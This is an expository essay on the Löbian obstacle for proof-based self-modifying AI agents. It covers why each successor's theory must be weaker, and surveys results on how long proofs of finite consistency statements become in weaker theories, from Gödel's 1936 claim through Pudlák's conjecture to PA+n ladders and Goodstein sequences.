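# Proof-length costs when each successor agent reasons in a weaker theory

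## Why an agent that demands proof builds successors with weaker theories

A self-modifying agent is a program that can rewrite its own code or build a successor program to take over its work. One design studied in AI safety research lets such an agent build a successor only after it has found a mathematical proof that the successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out this design in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft announced in *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013). A tiling agent approves successors of nearly the same design as itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The proof-based design conflicts with Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, and the simplest way to avoid the conflict is to give each successor weaker mathematical assumptions than its parent had.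 With weaker assumptions, a successor may need far longer proofs for conclusions that its parent reached quickly, and an agent that acts only on proofs can do nothing until it has one.

When Yudkowsky presented the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he argued for demanding proof because an agent may rewrite itself many times, and independent risks of catastrophe accumulate. With a one per cent risk at each of a hundred rewrites, the chance that all go well is about 37 per cent. A proof adds no separate risk at each step, because its conclusion is true whenever its axioms are. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper's model is very far from how a realistic AI would work. A commenter objected that there are so many possible models of future AI that work on any one of them will probably turn out irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a crude formal model at least lets people state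 precisely what it cannot do.

### Theories, proofs and kinds of sentence

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms that a program can recognise, and rules for drawing conclusions. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is the theorem. A program can check a proof mechanically. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover adding one, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. One of its theorems is that x + y = y + x for all x and y. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger.

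Proofs are strings of symbols, and Gödel showed how to code strings as numbers. PA can therefore express statements about proofs, including proofs in PA itself. T is the parent's theory and T′ is the successor's, and both contain PA. □φ abbreviates "some number codes a T-proof of φ", and □′φ is the same statement for T′.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Con(T) | T proves no contradiction | For PA: "no number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1" |
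| Soundness schema for T | "If T proves φ, then φ", one statement for each formula φ | "If PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4" |
| Δ0 sentence | A finite check decides it | "97 is prime" |
| Σ1 sentence | Some number passes a finite check | "Some odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors" |
| Π1 sentence | Every number passes a finite check | "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" |

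Provability statements such as □φ are Σ1, and Con(T) is Π1. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because the proof can give a specific number that makes the sentence true and include the computation that checks it. PA may not prove a true Π1 sentence, since no finite amount of checking covers every number. Many safety claims are Π1, such as "at every time step, the AI has not destroyed the world", provided that a computation can settle what happens up to any given step.

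Con(T) is also the weakest useful piece of the soundness schema. It is the case where φ is 0 = 1, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1". Consistency also implies the schema for every Π1 sentence, which means that if T is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true. If T proved a false Π1 sentence, some number would fail the check and PA could verify the failure, so T, which contains PA, would prove a contradiction.

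### The agent's criterion and the parent's argument

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G and takes an action only if it has found a proof, in its own theory, that the action leads either to G or to the null outcome. In the null outcome, a successor proves nothing and so does nothing, which does no harm but doesn't achieve G. If the null outcome weren't allowed, a parent would have to prove in advance that its successor will find a proof of some useful action, which is much harder than proving that the successor will do no damage.

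Now let the parent consider a successor with the same goal and the same rule of action. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor's code permits an action b only after the successor has found a T′-proof that b leads to G or to the null outcome.
2. So, for every action b that the successor takes, T′ proves that b leads to G or to the null outcome.
3. So every action b that the successor takes does lead to G or to the null outcome.
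4. If the successor takes no action, the null outcome follows.
5. Building the successor therefore leads to G or to the null outcome, which is what the parent's criterion demands.

The first two lines can be established by reading the code. Line 3 goes from "T′ proves it" to "it is so", which requires the soundness schema for T′, at least for sentences about the outcomes of actions. Since the whole argument has to be a proof in T, T must prove the schema.

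The same requirement appears in a different design. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action and an untrusted component that proposes alternatives. Each proposal must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the default. If the proof fails the check, the agent takes the default. Such an agent can approve a similar successor under two assumptions about the environment (roughly, that the action installs the successor and that the successor's default is good enough) and one about logic. The logical assumption is again that T proves the soundness schema for T′.

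### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem rules out the natural choice, which is to let the successor keep its parent's theory, so that T′ = T. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster state the theorem for PA in *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*: PA proves φ if and only if PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". When φ is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency.

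The proof relies on three properties of the standard provability formula (as Bailitis and colleagues point out, not every formula that expresses provability will do):

- if T proves χ, then T proves □χ;
- T proves that □(χ → θ) and □χ together imply □θ;
- T proves that □χ implies □□χ.

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence L for which T proves that L is equivalent to "□L → φ". The rest takes a few lines, all inside T:

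1. From the equivalence, □L implies □(□L → φ), and hence □L implies (□□L → □φ).
2. Since □L also implies □□L, it follows that □L implies □φ.
3. By the supposition, □φ implies φ, so □L implies φ.
4. "□L implies φ" is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore proves □L.
5. From □L and "□L implies φ", T proves φ.

Let φ be "action b leads to G or to the null outcome". By Löb's theorem, if T proved its own soundness schema, T would prove φ for every b, including the most harmful action available. In the design of Fallenstein and Soares, the agent would prove that its successor's default policy is the worst possible policy. A consistent theory can prove instances of its own schema only for sentences it already proves, where they are useless. If both generations use ZFC, the parent's argument therefore stops at line 3. This failure is the Löbian obstacle. A successor with the same theory and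 goal is as reliable as its parent, but the parent has no general proof of that.

The obstacle also prevents a failure that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. They describe an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. If it trusted its future self completely, it could reason that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button gets pressed later, so waiting is fine. It would reason the same way at every step and never press the button. An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button. Any way around the obstacle must also block the argument.

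### How the successor's theory must differ

If the parent's theory T is consistent and proves the soundness schema for the successor's theory T′, then T′ is strictly weaker than T. Whenever T′ proves a sentence φ, the statement □′φ is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves □′φ and, by the schema, φ. Every theorem of T′ is therefore a theorem of T. T also proves Con(T′), which is a case of the schema, but T′ is consistent and so cannot prove Con(T′), by Gödel's second theorem.

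If T proves only Con(T′) and not the whole schema, the same reasoning still works for Π1 sentences, so T proves all the Π1 theorems of T′ and at least one more.

In the simplest case, the successor reasons in PA and the parent reasons in PA plus the soundness schema for PA. The parent can approve the successor, but the successor cannot use the same argument to approve another agent that reasons in PA. Fallenstein and Soares give an example that starts seven such levels above ZFC and allows exactly seven rewrites. Infinite chains of theories, which appeared from 2013 on, have no last generation, but each step still weakens the theory in this way.

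### Why the parent does not read the proofs in advance

An agent has no difficulty trusting a specific proof that it can examine. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) notes that for each particular number m and formula φ, PA proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ". If m does code a PA-proof of φ, PA can repeat that proof. If it does not, PA can verify that with a finite check, and the implication holds trivially. But PA cannot prove the statement for all m at once. So a parent that knew exactly which proofs its successor would find could check them one by one and would never need the soundness schema.

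But the parent has to decide before those proofs exist, and it usually builds a successor in order to get a better reasoner. A parent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Fallenstein and Soares's work on the subject. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns this into a formal rule for tiling agents, which allows the successor's observations, internal states and outputs to appear only inside quantifiers. The parent may prove "whatever action the successor takes, it will first have found a proof", but its case may not depend on "the successor will take action 17". A reader of the Arbital page asked whether one could technically work through all the computations of the chess computer Deep Blue by hand. One could, but a parent that did the equivalent would have to do all of its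 successor's thinking before building it, for every observation the successor might ever make.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the difficulty rests on a confusion. An agent that acts on its proofs must already believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound, and this belief covers other agents' proofs too. That is a fair description of how an agent treats a proof it is shown. Approving a successor is harder, because the parent must reach a conclusion about proofs that nobody has found yet, and it needs the belief in soundness as a premise. With that premise, the parent is in effect reasoning in T plus the soundness schema for T. It can then approve a successor that reasons in T alone, which is weaker than the theory the parent used. If the successor is to have the extra premise too, the same problem arises one level up.

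Giving up strict proof may be a better way to avoid the problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and uses it as the starting point for simpler results about trust between agents. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle still fell into the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form. Agents that do insist on proof still have to give their successors a weaker theory for the parent's argument to work.

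### Three ways in which a weaker theory can cost something

The most familiar drawback is that some conclusions become unprovable, always including Con(T′). The successor will never take a worthwhile action that depends on one of them.

A conclusion may also still have a short proof that is hard to find. Checking a proof of 300 symbols is quick, but an alphabet of 50 symbols allows more than 10^509 strings of that length. How much this matters depends on how well the successor searches, so it is hard to generalize.

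The conclusion may instead stay provable while its shortest proof becomes too long to write down. Proof length here means the number of symbols in a proof, with numbers written in binary. This problem is the main concern in what follows, partly because better search can't remove it. If the shortest proof has a trillion symbols, an agent that must produce a proof has to write at least a trillion symbols, however well it searches. An agent that never finishes its proof does not act, so it does no direct harm, but it also fails to reach its goal, as it would if no proof existed.

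Finite consistency statements are the standard example. Con(T′, N) is the statement that no T′-proof of at most N symbols ends in a contradiction. The parent has a fixed-length proof of Con(T′) and obtains Con(T′, N) from it by substituting the number N, which takes 20 binary digits when N is one million. The successor cannot start from Con(T′), but it can still prove Con(T′, N) by checking each of the finitely many strings of at most N symbols and verifying that none is a proof of a contradiction. Written out for N equal to one million, this proof would be too long for any physical memory to hold. Whether the successor has a much shorter proof is a question about proof lengths, which logicians have studied since 1936.

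## How much shorter proofs become when consistency is assumed, 1936 to today

In a short 1936 paper, Kurt Gödel claimed that moving to a stronger theory can enormously shorten the proofs of theorems that the weaker theory can already prove. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, describes the claim for a series of theories that begins with PA. The second theory adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that for any two neighbouring theories in the series and any computable function f (one that some program can calculate), some theorem of the weaker theory has a proof of some length m in the stronger theory but no proof of length f(m) or less in the weaker one. This includes functions such as f(m) = 2^m and others that grow much faster.

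Gödel stated his claim without proof and measured length in steps, though a single step can contain a very long formula. Later logicians, starting with Mostowski in 1952, proved the claim for length in symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for steps in arithmetic with the usual symbols for addition and multiplication. Symbol count is the relevant measure for an agent that has to write its proofs down. The sharpest results on finite consistency also concern symbols, and Buss lists even a basic lower bound for steps as an open problem.

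Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that almost any strengthening has this effect. If a consistent theory T contains basic arithmetic and does not prove the sentence α, then adding α as an axiom shortens the proofs of some of T's theorems by more than any given computable function. These theorems have the form "α or ψ", which T + α proves immediately from α. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, gives a short proof. No program can decide whether ψ follows from T and the negation of α. If a computable function bounded the length of T's shortest proofs of these theorems, a program could decide this by checking all T-proofs up to the bound. The examples are artificial because they join the new axiom to an unrelated statement, and the theorem does not identify which ψ makes the proof long.

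### Proving finite consistency with and without Con(T)

Finite consistency statements Con(T, N) are more natural examples, and logicians know fairly exactly how large the gap is for them. Let T now be any consistent theory that contains PA, and let T + Con(T) be T with its own consistency as an extra axiom. (T could be a successor's theory and T + Con(T) its parent's.) T + Con(T) can prove Con(T, N) by substituting N into Con(T), and the length of this proof grows like log N, the number of digits in N. No proof could be much shorter, since Con(T, N) itself contains N.

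According to Monroe's *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026), the question of how long such proofs must be without Con(T) also goes back to Gödel. Harvey Friedman gave the first answer in an unpublished 1979 manuscript, and Pavel Pudlák published stronger results in 1986 and 1987. Both showed that the length of the proofs in T must be at least some fixed power of N.

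The proof adds a length bound to the proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Friedman (2017) sets it out in a few steps in *774: Goedel's Second: Proofs/2*. The argument relies on the fact that when T has a proof of k symbols, T can also prove that this proof exists, by coding it as a number and checking each line. Suppose the second proof takes about k² symbols, and let k be the square root of N.

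1. Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence A that T proves equivalent to "T has no proof of A with at most k symbols".
2. Suppose T did have a proof of A with at most k symbols. T could then prove, in about N symbols, that this proof exists. From A, T could also prove that no such proof exists. T would therefore prove a contradiction in about N symbols.
3. T is consistent, so every T-proof of A has more than k symbols.
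4. T can itself carry out the reasoning in step 2. This gives a T-proof of "if Con(T, N), then A", and the proof is very short compared with k.
5. A T-proof of Con(T, N) with far fewer than k symbols would therefore lead to a T-proof of A with at most k symbols, contrary to step 3.

The shortest T-proof of Con(T, N) has at least roughly √N symbols. Friedman's 1979 argument twice used the fact about checking proofs and gave a lower bound of only the fourth root of N. Friedman now suspects that checking a k-symbol proof takes little more than k symbols, in which case the bound would be close to N.

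Pudlák (2017) points out in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that the lower bound also implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved Con(T), it could prove every Con(T, N) in about log N symbols, which for large N is less than any fixed positive power of N.

### How T avoids checking every string

The number of strings to check is exponential in N. Pudlák found a much shorter proof of Con(T, N), whose length is polynomial in N (at most some fixed power of N).

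The natural way to show that a theory is consistent is to show that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. T cannot do this for all of its proofs at once, because no formula in T's language defines truth for every sentence of that language. But a proof of at most N symbols contains only formulas with at most N levels of nesting, and T can define truth for those. The lengths of this definition and of the T-proofs of its basic properties grow only polynomially in N.

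With this definition, let P(x) be the statement "in every proof of at most x symbols whose formulas have at most N levels of nesting, every line is true". T proves P(0) because there is nothing to check. It also proves that P(x) implies P(x + 1), because the last line of a longer proof is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines. T then derives P(1), P(2) and so on up to P(N). Since 0 = 1 is not true, no proof of at most N symbols ends in a contradiction. Each of the N derivations has polynomial length, so the whole proof does too. This argument does not extend to a proof of Con(T), because each N needs its own definition of truth.

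Pudlák's 1987 paper shortened the proof further. A proof of a contradiction with N symbols can be rearranged so that its formulas have only about √N levels of nesting, and a truth definition for d levels takes about d² symbols, which reduces this part to about N symbols. T can also prove P(N) without proving P for every smaller number. The argument first replaces P with a stronger property that holds for the sum and product of any two numbers that have it, and then builds N from its binary digits.

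| Result | Where it applies | Shortest T-proof of Con(T, N) |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman, 1979 | Standard formal systems | At least about N^(1/4) |
| Pudlák, 1986 | Consistent theories with basic arithmetic and efficiently checkable axioms | At least N^ε, for some fixed ε above 0 |
| Pudlák, 1986 | Sequential theories with finitely many axioms; also PA and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory | At most a polynomial in N |
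| Pudlák, 1987 | Proof systems with Rosser's C-rule | At least about N/(log N)² |
| Pudlák, 1987 | Sequential theories with finitely many axioms, with the C-rule | At most a constant times N |

A sequential theory is one that can code any finite list of its objects as a single object, which even very weak theories of arithmetic can do. Rosser's C-rule lets us name an object once we have proved that such an object exists, so later lines can use the name instead of repeating the description. Mathematicians do this routinely. Pudlák notes that the rule apparently shortens some proofs, though nobody has shown that it does.

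The linear upper bound is restricted to theories with finitely many axioms, so as it stands it does not cover PA, which has one induction axiom for each formula. It does not cover PA + Con(PA) either. PA plus one sentence proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms, so by Gödel's second theorem no finite set of axioms can replace the whole theory. Buss, however, states the bound for the usual theories of arithmetic without this restriction.

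The polynomial bound covers PA, and its proof carries over to PA plus one sentence σ. T can prove that all induction axioms up to the given level are true by applying induction to the truth definition itself. Because σ is a single formula of fixed size, the enlarged theory can also prove, in polynomial length, that σ is true under each definition. This extension to σ is derived from Pudlák's method. The argument does not cover every infinite list of axioms. Pudlák shows that, if one of his conjectures is right, every theory in a broad class can be extended to one that has no polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency.

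### The example N = 2^100

The number 2^100 is about 1.27 × 10^30 and has 101 binary digits. To prove Con(T, 2^100) in T + Con(T), one inserts these digits into a fixed argument. The proof is about a hundred digits long, plus a constant, and would probably fit on a few pages.

For T alone, the 1987 lower bound is N/(log N)² symbols. Here N is 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, and its base-2 logarithm is 100, so dividing N by 10,000 gives about 10^26 symbols. A machine writing a billion symbols per second would need about three billion years to write that many. The linear upper bound, where it applies, gives about 10^30 symbols. Both figures ignore constant factors that the theorems leave unspecified, so they indicate only the scale.

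The figure also depends on which lower bound one uses. An exponent of 1/2 would give 2^50, or about 10^15 symbols, which a large data centre could store. Friedman's original exponent of 1/4 would give 2^25, or about 34 million symbols, which a laptop could store. A claim that T has no practical proof of Con(T, 2^100) therefore needs the 1987 result and its assumptions about the proof system.

For larger numbers, the exponent no longer matters, because a short formula can define a number far too large to write out in digits, and a proof in T + Con(T) can use the formula instead. Pudlák proves a general version for the statements Con(T, f(N)), where f is an increasing computable function, its values are easy to check, and T proves that it has a value for every input. These statements have proofs of about log N symbols in T + Con(T), while their proofs in T need at least a fixed power of f(N)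 symbols.

Let f(N), for example, be a tower of N twos, so that f(3) is 2^(2^2), or 16. Then f(5) is 2^65,536. Even with the exponent 1/4, and again ignoring constants, T would need more than 10^4,900 symbols to prove Con(T, f(5)). This speed-up is smaller than the one in Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem, which exceeds every computable function, and it requires the stronger theory to prove Con(T). In exchange, it comes with explicit sentences that have a clear meaning. (Pudlák also describes a large speed-up from a conservative extension, which adds no new theorems in the old vocabulary.)

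However, Pudlák shows that T can prove that its long proof exists, that is, prove "T proves Con(T, f(N))", in only about log N symbols. The short proof considers two cases. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything. If T is consistent, it can check all the proofs up to the given length and confirm that none ends in a contradiction. Either way, T proves Con(T, f(N)). To get from "T proves Con(T, f(N))" to Con(T, f(N)) itself, T needs the relevant instance of its own soundness schema. T does prove that instance, since it already proves Con(T, f(N)), but only with a very long proof. Otherwise, the two short proofs together would give a short proof of Con(T, f(N)), which the lower bound excludes.

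### Pudlák's conjecture

Proofs of Con(T, N) in T have polynomial length for the theories in the table, so they are feasible when N is small. Pudlák asked in 1986 how long the proofs must be when T proves the finite consistency of a stronger theory, and he conjectured that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(T + Con(T), N). If T + Con(T) is consistent, exhaustive checking still works, but if the conjecture is true, no method can reduce the length to a fixed power of N.

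The difference would show at much smaller numbers than 2^100. For N = 1,000, a polynomial such as N² is only a million, but an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^1,699 strings of length 1,000, far too many to check. The conjecture by itself does not determine the proof length for any single N, because it concerns growth as N increases. But if the shortest proofs grew at anything like the rate of exhaustive checking, a proof in T for N = 1,000 would be too long to write out.

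In *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, Chow (2018) asked whether Nelson, a mathematician who trusted only theories much weaker than PA, could be shown a proof he would accept that no PA-proof of a contradiction has 2^100 or fewer symbols. Chow concluded that, if the conjecture is right, any such proof would be infeasibly long. The conjecture may not be needed for a number this large. A proof in a theory contained in PA is also a PA-proof, so the 1987 lower bound already suggests at least 10^26 symbols. Chow found the polynomial upper bound less interesting philosophically, since someone who finds T-proofs convincing presumably accepts Con(T) already. That is reasonable for people, but an agent that acts only on T-proofs cannot use Con(T) as a premise.

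One reason to believe the conjecture is the analogy with Gödel's theorem, by which a consistent theory T never proves the consistency of a theory that itself proves Con(T). Another is that if every theory T had polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statement Con(T + Con(T), N), then every T would also have such proofs for the theory formed by adding a consistency axiom to T any fixed number of times. This follows because Pudlák shows that if R has polynomial-length proofs of Con(S, N), and S has polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, N), then R has polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, N).

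A proof of the conjecture for all theories would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. The question "is T free of contradictions of at most N symbols?" is in coNP, because a contradiction would be a certificate for "no". If the two classes were equal, Pudlák's construction would give a theory S with polynomial-length proofs of all true statements of this kind. These would include Con(S + Con(S), N), so the conjecture would fail for S.

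### Stronger theories whose finite consistency is cheap to prove

The conjecture would be false if it covered every strengthening of T. Pavel Hrubeš constructed a counterexample, which Pudlák published with a proof.

For a sequential theory T with finitely many axioms, Hrubeš constructed a true, self-referential Π1 sentence φ that T does not prove, although T has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements Con(T + φ, N). By Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem, adding φ to T still enormously shortens the proofs of some theorems that T already proves.

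Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, found a natural example for PA. It uses a computable function F that has a value for every input but grows too fast for PA to prove this. Slow consistency, Con*(PA), is the statement that for every n, if F(n) has a value, then the fragment of PA with induction only for formulas up to complexity level n is consistent. Since F always has a value, this covers every fragment, and any contradiction in PA would appear in one of them. Con*(PA) is therefore true if and only if Con(PA) is true. But PA cannot derive Con(PA) from Con*(PA), because it cannot prove that F always has a value.

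In strength, PA + Con*(PA) lies strictly between PA and PA + Con(PA). PA does not prove Con*(PA), and PA + Con*(PA) does not prove Con(PA). Freund and Pakhomov showed that PA has polynomial-length proofs of Con(PA + Con*(PA), N). Their argument has two parts:

- A weak fragment of PA proves that, for every x, if F(x) has a value, then PA + Con*(PA) has no contradiction of at most x symbols.
- For each particular N, PA has a polynomial-length proof that F(N) has a value.

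Inserting N into the general statement and combining the two proofs gives the result. The method does not refute Pudlák's conjecture, because Freund and Pakhomov also prove that the general statement in the first part fails when Con(PA) replaces Con*(PA). The two examples show that T can have short proofs of the finite consistency of a theory stronger than T. If the conjecture is right, adding the full statement Con(T) to T is enough to rule out such short proofs.

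### Where the conjecture stands in 2026

Monroe describes the conjecture as open and gives a new condition under which the proofs are short. Let T be a sequential theory with finitely many axioms, and suppose that a certain weak theory of arithmetic proves "if T is consistent, then T + φ is consistent". Then T has polynomial-length proofs of Con(T + φ, N). The condition cannot hold for φ = Con(T) when T + Con(T) is consistent, because T + Con(T) would then prove its own consistency. An earlier version of Monroe's paper proposed that a similar condition, with a somewhat stronger theory in place of the weak one, holds exactly when the proofs are short. Monroe now refutes this with Hrubeš's construction.

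Monroe also asks, more generally, whether every true theory T has some true extension whose finite consistency T cannot prove in polynomial length. The answer is yes exactly when no proof system for propositional logic is optimal, meaning that none has proofs within a polynomial of the shortest proofs in every other system. Monroe shows that if T has any such extension, then for every sufficiently large k it has one that states the exact value of the kth Busy Beaver number, which is the longest time that a halting Turing machine with k states can run. This result does not show that any such extension exists.

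*A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) includes a stronger conjecture, under which the missing proofs would be almost exponentially long, at about 2^(N(1−ε)) symbols. The paper notes that this lower bound cannot hold for every N, because one can add any particular statement, such as the one for N = 1,000, to the theory as an axiom and then prove it in one line. The bound can hold only for large enough N, and it is unclear how large N must be.

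Even if the conjecture is false, T + Con(T) could not verify a general method for producing the short proofs. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) reports this result as a 2020 theorem of Pudlák's. Suppose T + Con(T) proved that some efficient program outputs a T-proof of Con(T + Con(T), N) for every N. Each statement Con(T + Con(T), N) is Π1, and T + Con(T) proves that every Π1 theorem of T is true. Then T + Con(T) would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) generalizes this argument, showing that any proof that all the required proofs exist yields a proof of relative consistency.

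T cannot prove that it lacks short proofs of some family of statements, either. An inconsistent theory has short proofs of everything, so proving this in T would also prove Con(T). Monroe describes this as a standard folklore argument. An agent reasoning in T could search for short proofs of Con(T + Con(T), N) as N grows, but it could never prove in T that no polynomial in N bounds the length of the shortest proofs.

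## Finite chains, 2011 to 2013: lost theorems and lengthened proofs

In 2011 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, examined whether a machine that changes itself only after a proof can speed up its own reasoning. He started from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. In Christiano's version, a machine A has a fixed amount of time to work on a problem. It spends the first half checking pairs made up of a candidate program A′ and a string P. If P proves that A′ does better at the problem than A, A becomes A′. If no pair passes, A spends the second half running its original solver on the problem.

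Suppose A′ is a copy of A with a faster proof checker, so it can examine more pairs in the same time. To approve A′ on that ground, A must prove that none of the additional pairs leads to a harmful rewrite. This requires A to prove the soundness schema for its own axioms, which Löb's theorem rules out. Christiano concluded that if A′ considers a rich enough set of proofs, A can prove the later rewrites safe only if it can prove directly that the final program is better, in which case A could switch to that program without the search. His argument was informal because he had found a formal version very difficult and unenlightening.

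A reader asked about a copy of A that runs twice as fast. Christiano answered that A could accept it if A could prove that its original solver always does better with more time, and if the copy also committed to spending less time on proof search. The reader also objected that no rewrite could gain more than a factor of two, since A spends only half its time on the search. Christiano replied that the right comparison is with a machine that never improves its own search. A self-improving machine might spend a quarter of its time doubling its search speed, then an eighth doubling it again, then a sixteenth, and so on. After ten doublings it would search 1,024 times as fast and would have used less than half its time. His argument suggests that there is no obvious way to achieve this kind of repeated speedup.

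This exchange concerns how many proofs a machine can examine, but the length of the proofs matters too. If a machine tries all strings over a 50-symbol alphabet in order of length, a 1,024-fold speed-up lets it search strings that are fewer than two symbols longer. A weaker theory that lengthened the proof it needed by two symbols would cancel the whole gain. (A cleverer search would lose less.)

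Comments on *AI reflection problem*, a post prompted by a 2011 talk by Yudkowsky, discuss ways to keep the same theory. One is to prove that the new theorem prover and the old one prove the same sentences. This would let a machine copy or speed up its prover, but, as a commenter pointed out, it does not justify the rule of acting on what the prover proves, which again requires soundness. Another proposal keeps the proof searcher fixed and lets it replace only the program that acts. The proposer expected this to preserve most of the speed-up, but another commenter suspected that the searcher would still have to reason about itself, since the acting program might modify the searcher.

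### The ladder above PA

Christiano also considered giving the first agent a theory strong enough to lose some strength at every rewrite. He credited Yudkowsky with comparing this strength to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens when a cell divides. Christiano's theories add consistency statements to PA. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft uses the soundness schema, which supports the parent's whole argument:

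- PA+1 is PA plus the soundness schema for PA.
- PA+2 is PA+1 plus the soundness schema for PA+1, and each later PA+n adds the schema for the theory before it.
- PA+ω contains the axioms of PA+n for every finite n.

An agent that reasons in PA+3 can therefore have three generations of successors, the last of which reasons in PA. An agent that reasons in PA+ω can choose any finite n for its successor, such as a million, but that choice limits the number of later generations.

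The sequence continues with PA+(ω+1), which adds the soundness schema for PA+ω. The labels are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The theories exist only for ordinals that a program can represent. An agent at ω·2 could choose ω+5 for its successor, which would allow five more rewrites before a descendant had to choose a finite number. The number of generations is finite from any starting ordinal, because every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member and an endless descent would have none.

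Christiano's main objection to this approach was philosophical. People seem to reason about changing themselves more robustly than these agents do, and it is unclear whether an agent with a long telomere could ever justify becoming a system that reasons about self-modification correctly. He also noted that the mathematics becomes more complex because each added axiom has to describe the agent built so far, but he considered this fairly unimportant. That seems right, because a single formula can define provability in PA+n for every finite n, so a larger n requires little more than its additional digits.

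### What PA loses on Goodstein sequences

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the loss between PA+1 and PA with Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence begins with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way until no number above 2 appears. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1. The second rewrites the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and later steps do the same with larger bases. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1, or 26. This equals 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, so the next number is 2·4² + 2·4 + 1, or 41. The sequence continues to 60 and 83, but it eventually falls to zero. Kirby and Paris (1982) give the number of steps, which has more than 121 million digits.

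Replacing the base with ω at each stage shows why every such sequence ends. The numbers 4, 26 and 41 become ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 and ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. According to MathWorld, changing the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals cannot descend forever, for the same reason that the chain of agents cannot.

Kirby and Paris showed that PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. PA can prove it for each individual starting number, and can also prove that such a proof exists for every starting number. The soundness schema then lets PA+1 prove that every sequence ends.

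This last step requires the version of the schema for formulas with a variable, which gives "for every n, if PA proves that the sequence from n ends, then it ends". The parent's argument requires this version too, because that argument covers every action b. If PA+1 had the schema only for individual sentences, it would not prove the general theorem. When PA proves φ, it already proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". When it doesn't, that statement follows from the true Π1 sentence "PA does not prove φ". By a standard result, adding true Π1 sentences to PA never yields Goodstein's theorem.

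A method of Gerhard Gentzen's gives an estimate of the length of PA's proof for one starting number, though the estimate is an unpublished derivation. PA needs induction up to the ordinal that corresponds to the starting number. Gentzen's method turns induction up to an ordinal α for a more complex formula into induction up to ω^α for a simpler one. Each application adds one ω to the tower of exponents and roughly doubles the length of the formula. Sommer (1995), in *Transfinite induction within Peano arithmetic*, determined the general relation between formula complexity and the strength of such induction.

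| Starting numbers below | Towers of ω's that suffice |
|---|---|
| 16 | 3 high |
| 65,536 | 4 high |
| 2^65,536 (19,729 decimal digits) | 5 high |
| 2^(2^65,536) | 6 high |

The height grows like the iterated logarithm of the starting number, which is the number of times one can take the logarithm before reaching 1. The number 2^(2^65,536) has more digits than anyone could write. A single PA proof with a tower six high, whose formulas are about 64 times as long as the original formula, therefore covers every starting number that anyone could write in digits. To use the proof for a particular n, an agent must also write down n and verify that it lies below the limit. The work this takes is at most a fixed power of the number of digits in n. An agent that reasons in PA+1 also has to write down n, so it saves little.

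The saving is large only when a short formula defines a huge starting number. Let the starting number be a tower of K twos. A proof in PA+1 can substitute this definition into the general theorem, which takes about log K symbols plus a constant. A proof in PA needs at least on the order of K symbols. This bound follows from Caicedo's exact calculation of how long Goodstein sequences last, together with standard results in proof theory that limit how large a number PA can prove to exist with a proof of a given length. With K equal to 2^100, PA+1 would probably need a few pages, while PA would need something like 10^30 symbols, ignoring constant factors.

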